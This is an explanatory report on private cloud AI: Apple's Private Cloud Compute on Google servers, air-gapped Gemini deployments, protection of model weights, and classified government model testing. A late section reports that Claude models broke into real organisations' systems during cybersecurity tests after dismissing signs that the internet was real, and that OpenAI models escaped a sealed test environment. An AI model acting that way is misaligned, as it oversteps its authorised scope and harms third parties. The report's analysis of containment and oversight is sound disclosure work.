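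## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and its move to Google's data centres

Apple runs some of its AI on Private Cloud Compute, a service whose servers it designed so that its own staff can't read what users send. In June 2026 it began extending the service to Google's data centres. Google makes competing phones and AI models. It also has physical access to the machines, and confidential computing protects least well against physical access.

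### Apple's five requirements

Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs, handles simple tasks on the device and sends harder ones to larger models on servers. Apple introduced those servers, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in June 2024. They used Apple's own chips and a stripped-down operating system based on the iPhone's and the Mac's. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements and the mechanisms meant to meet them:

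1. The server keeps nothing after it has answered. It deletes each request and regularly recycles the memory that handled it. At every restart, the Secure Enclave, a security processor inside Apple's chips, picks a new random key for the disk, which makes anything left there unreadable.
2. Technology enforces the guarantees. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers it has checked can open it, and the Secure Enclave stops anyone from copying the servers' keys. The servers run only code that Apple has signed.
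3. Staff have no privileged access, even during an outage. Apple left out remote login and debugging tools, as Amazon later did with Mantle. Only specific, pre-approved logs and measurements can leave a server.
4. An attacker can't single out a user. Requests carry no name or account, a relay hides the phone's internet address, and only a few servers can open any one request. Apple also takes detailed images of the components before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre.
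5. Outsiders can inspect the software. Apple publishes it and lists every version in a public log, and phones send data only to servers running a listed version.

### One request, from phone to server and back

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices to trace how it uses Private Cloud Compute (PCC). They found that summarising an email uses PCC but proofreading one doesn't. Apple's software didn't tell the user when it was using PCC, and the researchers found no setting that kept Apple Intelligence on the device.

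Before sending any request, the phone proves to an Apple identity service that it is a genuine, eligible device. Apple then uses a blind signature to issue it a long-lived token. The phone scrambles the token, Apple signs it without being able to read it, and the phone unscrambles it with the signature intact. Apple can later confirm that it signed the token but can't tell which phone has it. The phone exchanges the long-lived token for a batch of one-time tokens and keeps about 50 ready to use, as Zhou, Zhao and colleagues found in *Too Private to Tell* (2026).

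After the identity check, all traffic goes through a relay run by an outside company such as Cloudflare or Fastly. The company running the relay can see the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Apple receives the request but sees only the relay's address. This protects the user only as long as that company and Apple don't compare records.

When the user asks for the summary, Apple's load balancer offers the phone a small group of servers. The phone checks each server's attestation and encrypts the email for those that pass. The relay forwards the request to a gateway, which checks a one-time token but cannot decrypt the email. One of the chosen servers decrypts the email, and the model writes the summary. The server then returns the summary and deletes both the summary and the email.

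Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers limits what an attacker gains by taking over one server. If the phone picks m of n servers at random, the chance that the attacker's server can open a given request is m/n. With invented figures of 10,000 servers and groups of 50, that is 0.5%. Over 200 requests, the chance of opening at least one rises to about 63%, so a regular user would probably send something the attacker could read. But the attacker couldn't choose the user, and wouldn't know who had sent the text unless the text itself gave it away, as an email from a hospital usually would.

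### How the public log works

When Apple releases a new version of the server software, it adds the software's fingerprints to a log that anyone can read. Outsiders can detect it if Apple removes an entry. The phone compares the fingerprints in a server's attestation with the log, and encrypts requests only for servers whose software is listed.

Suppose Apple, perhaps under a secret court order, wrote a version of the server software that copied every email. If Apple left it off the log, phones would refuse to use the servers running it. If Apple listed it, the entry would be a permanent public record, and Apple has promised to publish the software itself within 90 days. The servers could still copy emails during those 90 days, so the log discourages secret spying but can't prevent it.

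The user has to trust the phone's software to make the comparison, and Apple writes that software too. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol, but found that the system handles tokens differently in some ways from what the documentation describes.

### What outside researchers found

In October 2024 Apple extended its bug bounty to PCC, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. SecurityWeek reports that the rewards run from $50,000 to $1 million and that Apple released source code for key components, including those that check attestations and filter logs. Researchers can also run the server software on a Mac, in Apple's Virtual Research Environment.

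Few cloud companies give outsiders this much access, but it has limits. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple publishes only part of the source code and that nobody can compile it into a program identical to Apple's, whereas Cohere's customers can do this with Cohere's code. Researchers therefore have to reverse-engineer Apple's compiled programs.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw that a researcher at the security company found using the Virtual Research Environment. The flaw was in the program that unpacks software with full privileges while a server starts. The program did not check file names inside an archive, so a malicious archive could place files outside its own folder. A function meant to validate the configuration was empty in Apple's published source code. The researcher redirected the server's operational data to another machine, and Apple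 paid a $150,000 bounty.

Apple describes the flaw more cautiously in the public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, writing that an attacker "in a privileged network position may be able to leak sensitive information". The attacker would first have needed a position inside the network. Apple has fixed the flaw. The phone's check would not have caught it, because the vulnerable software was Apple's own listed version, but an outsider was able to find it because Apple had published the software.

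Dittmar and colleagues studied the anonymous tokens and found that PCC accepted tokens from two different devices in one request, accepted the same "one-time" token up to five times, and did not check the signature on the long-lived token. These faults weaken Apple's control over who uses the service but don't expose anyone's email. Another weakness affects privacy more directly, because anyone who has both tokens and the random value that comes with each one-time token can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple sends all three only to the server that processes the request. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol.

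Zhou and colleagues stole tokens from one Mac and used them on another, and this use counted against the victim's daily allowance. The attack requires malware on the victim's Mac and, in its simplest form, a click on "Allow". It doesn't reveal the victim's requests. The attack works partly because the tokens are anonymous, so Apple can't use them to tell the thief from the owner. Apple made the tokens harder to reach in macOS 26.2, but the researchers found that other methods might still work, and Apple was preparing more patches.

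Apple's promise not to store requests is harder to test from outside. Dittmar and colleagues found that PCC's answers did not depend on earlier requests. That fits the promise, but a server could store requests without using them in later answers.

Researchers also can't watch Apple install its servers. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over that process, according to a report published by Apple (2026). The examination covered the year to April 30, 2026, which ended before Apple announced the move to Google.

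### What Apple placed on Google Cloud

Apple announced the expansion of Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to Google's data centres on June 8, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple still runs PCC on its own chips, but uses Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools.

Apple's earlier server model had trailed its competitors. Dittmar and colleagues ran a common test of general knowledge on it between December 2025 and March 2026. On a public leaderboard for the same test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was ahead of it by 16.7% to 22.8%. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company used "the technologies behind" Gemini to build the new generation of Apple Foundation Models. NVIDIA describes these as "custom-built by Apple and Google". The hospital email would therefore go to Apple's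 model inside PCC, not to Google's public Gemini service.

The table shows who supplies or controls each part of PCC on Google Cloud.

| Part | Who supplies or controls it |
|---|---|
| Data centres and servers | Google |
| Accelerators | NVIDIA (Blackwell chips in confidential mode) |
| Main processors | Intel (with TDX, its protection for virtual machines) |
| Titan, a security chip that checks how the server starts | Google |
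| Software on the host machine | Apple and Google, who developed it together as open source |
| PCC software | Apple, which alone approves the versions that phones will trust |
| Models | Apple, using Gemini technology |
| Keys verified through attestation | A separate protected virtual machine, isolated from outside input |

If the design works, neither Apple's staff nor Google's can use the keys that decrypt a request. Google can still measure how much computing Apple rents from it. Neither company explains in its announcement whether Google can see the models' weights. Google helped build the models and probably knows a good deal about them already, so the barrier mainly protects users' data.

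In July Apple added a pop-up that asks for permission before sending data to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026). Apps can also send data directly to models from companies such as Anthropic and Google. In the *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), Apple engineers warned developers that PCC's guarantees do not cover those models.

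### Which requirements rest on new assumptions

Apple states that its five requirements are unchanged. In 2024 it met them with its own chips and data centres, but on Google Cloud it relies on other companies for both.

The rule against storage depended partly on the Secure Enclave, which made the disk unreadable at every restart. Apple describes no equivalent for Google's servers in its June announcement, though it says it frequently replaces the running copies of shared software. "Stateless" has also become a looser term. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a new topic in Apple's PCC Security Guide on an agent that holds conversations with "bounded cross-request state", meaning it can carry some information from one request to the next.

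The technical guarantees now depend on Intel and NVIDIA. On August 11, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) disclosed flaws in the firmware for Intel's TDX that could let someone in control of the host machine bypass attestation or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers. But Google also controls the host machines, so Apple's users rely on it to fix flaws that it would be well placed to exploit.

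Apple anticipated this problem and does not rely on TDX alone to keep out Google's administrators. Its ban on privileged access also covers the software on the host. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Apple and Google made this software open source so that outsiders could inspect it. In most confidential computing, the customer treats the host as hostile and never examines its software.

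The protection against targeting a user is the hardest to maintain, because Google's technicians can open the servers. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in PCC, so nobody should be able to add an unlisted one. For parts that could leak users' data, Apple also requires attestations that trace back to at least two independent companies. A key stolen from an Intel processor, as in the 2025 attacks, would therefore not be enough to fake a server. But Google makes Titan, so if Titan and Intel were the only two sources of attestation for some part, Google would control one and have physical access to the other. The relay and the anonymous tokens would still make it hard to find a particular person's requests.

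Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, acknowledged such threats in June when he presented a four-level scale for cloud AI security. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Level 0 relies on policies, while Level 3 includes defences against tampering with hardware before it reaches the data centre. The scale is useful, but Apple wrote it, and the top level closely matches PCC's design.

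Outside inspection depends on how much Apple releases. Apple has promised to publish all the software for Google's servers and to give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. It also said PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping" towards full protection during the summer preview, but did not list what was missing at first. The technical details were due in the Security Guide later in 2026, but none of the topics ConductAtlas recorded are about Google Cloud.

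### Google's and Meta's own versions

In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a similar system for its own AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it supports features on Google's Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. Google trains the Gemini models, designs the chips, runs the data centres and writes the phones' software, so no outside developer's weights need protection. The barrier has to keep users' data from the rest of Google, and no second company has to approve the software.

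At launch, Google relied on a design review by an outside auditor, NCC Group, and promised to give outsiders better ways to verify the system later. NCC Group's Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) examined selected parts of the system and concluded that Google had tightly limited the risk to users' data unless the organisation as a whole decided to expose it.

Google is also moving away from the stateless approach. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a memory that stays on the server and works across a user's devices. An assistant that remembers last month's hospital email is more useful, but the server then keeps data between requests that an attacker could steal.

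Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them, but a model has to read them to summarise them. If a user opts in, the phone first checks the server's software against a log held by another company, which makes it harder for Meta to change the software secretly. The phone then sends the messages through an outside relay to the server's TEE, with credentials that don't identify the user. Meta still owns the machines and writes the app that makes the check, so the design protects better against a dishonest employee than against Meta itself.

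## Running and testing models on closed networks

Apple's users still depend on servers that Google's technicians can open. An organisation can avoid such dependence by running a model in its own building and cutting the network connection, so that its prompts reach neither the developer nor a cloud provider. But if it runs a closed model such as Gemini, the developer has to rely on the customer to protect the weights, which are now in a room that the customer controls.

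### Gemini on a single server

In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, began offering Google's Gemini on a single server that can be installed in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the server as a Dell machine with eight Nvidia accelerators, built to a design that Google has certified. Customers do not share servers. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the machine, not Google.

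Driggers said the model stays in volatile memory, so "as soon as the power is off, the model is gone." Someone who unplugged the server and carried it away would therefore have no readable weights. By default, a user's prompts and the model's answers also disappear at the end of each session, though the customer can choose to save them.

If anyone interferes with the server's confidential computing protections, the server shuts down, records the violation and must then be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. A bank that relied on one server would presumably lose access to the model until a replacement arrived, even if someone triggered the shutdown by accident during a repair.

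To install a new version of Gemini, the customer connects the server to Google over a private line. For customers who can never allow such a connection, Cirrascale unplugs the old server, erases it and delivers another with the new version installed.

The usage records Cirrascale needs depend on how the customer pays. It offers pricing per token, per user or at a flat rate per server. Per-token pricing requires someone to report a token count to Cirrascale, but the flat rate does not.

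### How disconnected the server is

VentureBeat describes the server as fully disconnected from the internet, but Google's own documents suggest that only some versions are. Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's cloud software outside its data centres, has an air-gapped form and a connected form. Sambi (2026) explains in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the air-gapped form has no outside connection and uses hardware supplied by Google. The connected form runs on the customer's own hardware, and Google manages the software.

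The single-server product in Google Cloud's documentation is the connected version, which needs a constant internet connection. It uses a Dell server with eight Nvidia accelerators, like Cirrascale's. The server repeatedly sends Google proof that it is running approved software, in an exchange called a heartbeat. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines that hold the model shut down until it resumes. A 45-minute internet failure would leave the bank without its model for about the last 15 minutes.

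Driggers also told VentureBeat that customers would get "full blown Gemini". Google's documentation for the single server lists one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster member of a family Google released in 2025. In April Google added a preview of newer Flash models for connected customers with newer Nvidia chips. The documentation is the better guide to what customers will get, since they have to set up the product from it.

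Cirrascale (2026) announced that it would offer both connected and air-gapped deployments, so a customer can probably buy a fully isolated Gemini from it. That would be Google's air-gapped version, which Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Google Cloud announced in 2025 that US agencies could use the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work. A bank that needs an air gap should ask which version it is buying.

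In the connected form, all of a customer's data still stays on its premises and within its local network, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The bank can't look inside the sealed virtual machine to confirm this for its contracts, but it can limit which addresses the server may contact and measure how much it sends. A heartbeat should be small and regular, so a burst of traffic after someone submits a long contract would be suspicious.

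### Protecting the weights from the customer

Google's main technical protection is encrypted memory, with keys that go only to approved software. Google also requires the server's identification numbers in the customer's order and sends a technician to install the software. These steps make it harder to pass off another machine as the certified one.

The server probably keeps an encrypted copy of the weights on its drives, so the promise that the model exists only in volatile memory probably refers to the readable copy. The virtual machines have to load the weights from somewhere when the heartbeat resumes after an outage, and Google's specification includes six large drives for those machines' data.

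A customer who wanted the weights would attack the server while it was running. The certified server has Intel processors and DDR5 memory, a combination vulnerable to the TEE.fail attack, and the customer may have the physical access that the attack requires. Driggers did not say whether the circuit board used in the attack would trigger the server's tamper detection.

Google therefore still has to rely partly on contracts and on its choice of customers. A large bank is a safer host than a little-known company because it could lose its reputation and its banking licence. Offering only a Flash model on the single server also limits what Google could lose, though that may not be why Google did it.

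Other developers were slower to take this risk. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini in 2025 as the first leading closed model that companies could run on their own premises. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supported this for its latest models.

### OpenAI at Los Alamos and in companies' data centres

OpenAI made an exception for the US government in January 2025, when it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network. By August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 for researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Their work includes studying how plutonium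 ages.

Los Alamos's announcement mentions no sealed hardware or heartbeat to protect o3's weights. OpenAI needed these protections less than Google does with commercial customers, because a nuclear weapons laboratory already has guards, vetted staff and severe penalties for leaks. RAND's guide recommends completely isolated networks only at its highest security level. The weights may therefore be safer from foreign spies at Los Alamos than in an ordinary data centre, although the US government has them.

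OpenAI's plans for companies are more modest. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Dell to connect its coding agent, Codex, to Dell's AI Data Platform, which stores and organises data that companies keep on their own premises. DataCenterNews reported that the work could extend to ChatGPT Enterprise and other products that customers reach through OpenAI's API. Such connections don't require OpenAI to install any weights on the customer's premises. If Codex sends a company's code to OpenAI's servers for the model to read, the company gets little of the privacy that Los Alamos has.

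In June, ConductAtlas recorded new rules in OpenAI's terms for software that customers install on their own systems. OpenAI's *Service terms* allow a customer to copy and run this software, but only for use with OpenAI's services. The customer may not modify it or pass it on, and must permanently delete every copy when the contract ends. The rules could cover a small connecting program or something much larger. OpenAI could not easily check that a customer had deleted a copy from a closed network.

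### Open-weight models

An open-weight model avoids most of these difficulties because anyone may download its weights, so they don't need to be protected from theft by the customer. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Staff can download it on a connected computer, compare its cryptographic hash with the one the developer published, scan the files for malicious code and carry the drive into the closed facility.

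The bank then needs no heartbeat or visiting technician. It can train the model further on its own documents and use it for as long as it likes, though it has to pay for the hardware and the staff. It can still use Google's software, because Google Distributed Cloud also runs open models.

A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the one the developer released, but not that the developer trained the model honestly. Someone could train a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular bank, and the file would still match its fingerprint. An air gap would stop the model from sending anything out, but staff might carry the insecure code to a connected system.

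If a bank fine-tunes an open model on confidential contracts, the model may repeat parts of them. The bank then has to guard the fine-tuned weights as carefully as the contracts, and shouldn't copy the weights to a less secure network.

### Why governments test models inside classified systems

Closed networks also let governments test models on subjects that developers aren't allowed to know about. A developer needs to find out before release whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. A tester has to know the correct answers to mark the model's, and in the United States information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The marks can be secret too, because if a model offers five possible methods and the tester marks the third as correct, anyone who sees the mark learns which method works.

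The questions, answers and scores therefore have to stay on a system approved for such secrets, and the model has to run there too. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet this way. Its specialists tried to make the model reveal dangerous information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

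After about a year, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list so that people outside the classified system could see it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. To test the classifier without showing the NNSA its customers' conversations, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the right labels.

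The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and wrongly flagged none of the others. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a missed weapons prompt, these figures also show how much of the test was about weapons:

share of weapons prompts = (100 − 96.2) / (100 − 94.8) = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73%

Such prompts are rare in real traffic. Only about a quarter of the test prompts were harmless, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified those as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

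Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, considers the exercise security theatre. According to the institute, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. But a model might still help by combining public facts, and only people who know the secrets can tell whether it has. The NNSA could settle the question by publishing its results, but that might reveal the secrets.

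Anthropic therefore receives a filtered account of how its model performed, and the government may know more about Claude's nuclear knowledge than Anthropic does. The tests also depend on good relations between the two, and a dispute over military uses of Claude, involving weapons and surveillance, put the tests in doubt. In February 2026, during that dispute, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. An NNSA spokesperson told the Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

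Classified systems can still involve cloud providers. In June, NNSA (2026) announced that it had built a cloud environment for secret nuclear data with Amazon Web Services. It was the first such environment approved to process this data across the whole agency, and its first AI work will be for the Genesis Mission, a government programme that uses AI for science.

### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

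A closed test network also protects outsiders from the model. In a common cybersecurity test, a model tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. Developers switch off the usual misuse filters to measure the model's full abilities, so they rely heavily on the network to contain it.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the connection, and neither noticed that a faulty configuration had left it open.

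Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a group of runs that also had internet access. One of the missed runs contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic dated to January, so the problem had gone undetected for more than six months. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also agreed to an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

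Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models were also partly at fault, because they had dismissed evidence that the internet they were using was real. A better-behaved model might have stopped, but blocking internet access would have prevented all four incidents, whether or not the models recognized that the internet was real.

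Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules require testers to check the isolation before every evaluation. Testers should first ask the model to look for a way out of the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access, and should monitor each run live so they can stop it. Prompts should now tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claiming that there is no connection.

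Under these rules, the test environment still needs one outside connection, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers and sends its commands to the test environment through the API. Testers could remove that connection by moving the model's weights into the test environment, as the NNSA's classified work requires, but the developer would then have to trust them with the weights.

A bank should also check that a disconnected server is actually isolated. The management computer inside the Dell server that Google certifies can have its own network cable, and someone could unplug the main cables, forget that one and believe that the server was isolated. The bank can test this by trying to reach an outside address from every part of the system and by recording any traffic that crosses the edge of its network.

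### What the developer can no longer do

A developer whose model runs on a closed network can't watch for misuse. Anthropic made this point in court in 2026, after the Pentagon labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. Officials feared that the company might interfere with Claude during a war. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied that it "does not have the access required to disable the technology", according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). In a later filing, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and could not see how the Pentagon used its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday reported that this filing concerned classified military networks.

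Anthropic needed the court to believe this, but the claim fits the way a closed network operates. It also helps explain why the two sides fought so hard over the contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude to fire weapons without human involvement or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, but it had no technical way to check whether the military kept such a promise. For companies using Fable, it had insisted on storing prompts for 30 days because it thought it would otherwise miss some misuse.

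The customer can do some of the monitoring itself, with software on the closed network that scans prompts for misuse and alerts its security team. This may catch a rogue employee, but it won't help if the misuse is the customer's policy.

Fixes also take longer to reach disconnected servers. If someone finds a new way around Gemini's safeguards, the fix can't be installed until the next delivery. With deliveries every 30 days, that delay would average 15 days, plus however long the customer takes to test and approve the fix. The same delay applies to fixes for flaws in the chips' firmware, such as those in Intel's TDX that Google disclosed in August. An air gap makes most flaws harder to exploit from outside, but it doesn't stop an employee who has access to the network from exploiting them.

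The developer's ability to withdraw a model varies more between the arrangements:

| Arrangement | What protects the weights from the customer | How the developer could withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on the customer's own server, connected | Encrypted memory, Google's checks and the contract | Refuse the heartbeat, so that the model shuts down |
| Gemini, air-gapped | Encrypted memory and the contract | Ask the customer to return or erase the server |
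| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The laboratory's own security and the agreement with OpenAI | Ask the laboratory to delete it |
| An open-weight model | Nothing; the weights are public | It can't |

A copy of Fable 5 on a disconnected server would have kept working when Anthropic took the model offline in June. Many customers would pay for protection against such shutdowns, but it would also keep a model running after its developer had found it dangerous.

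A developer could compromise by issuing keys that expire. The customer would have to carry in a new key every few months, and the developer could refuse to supply one. A bank might accept that, but the Pentagon almost certainly would not, because it feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of a war.
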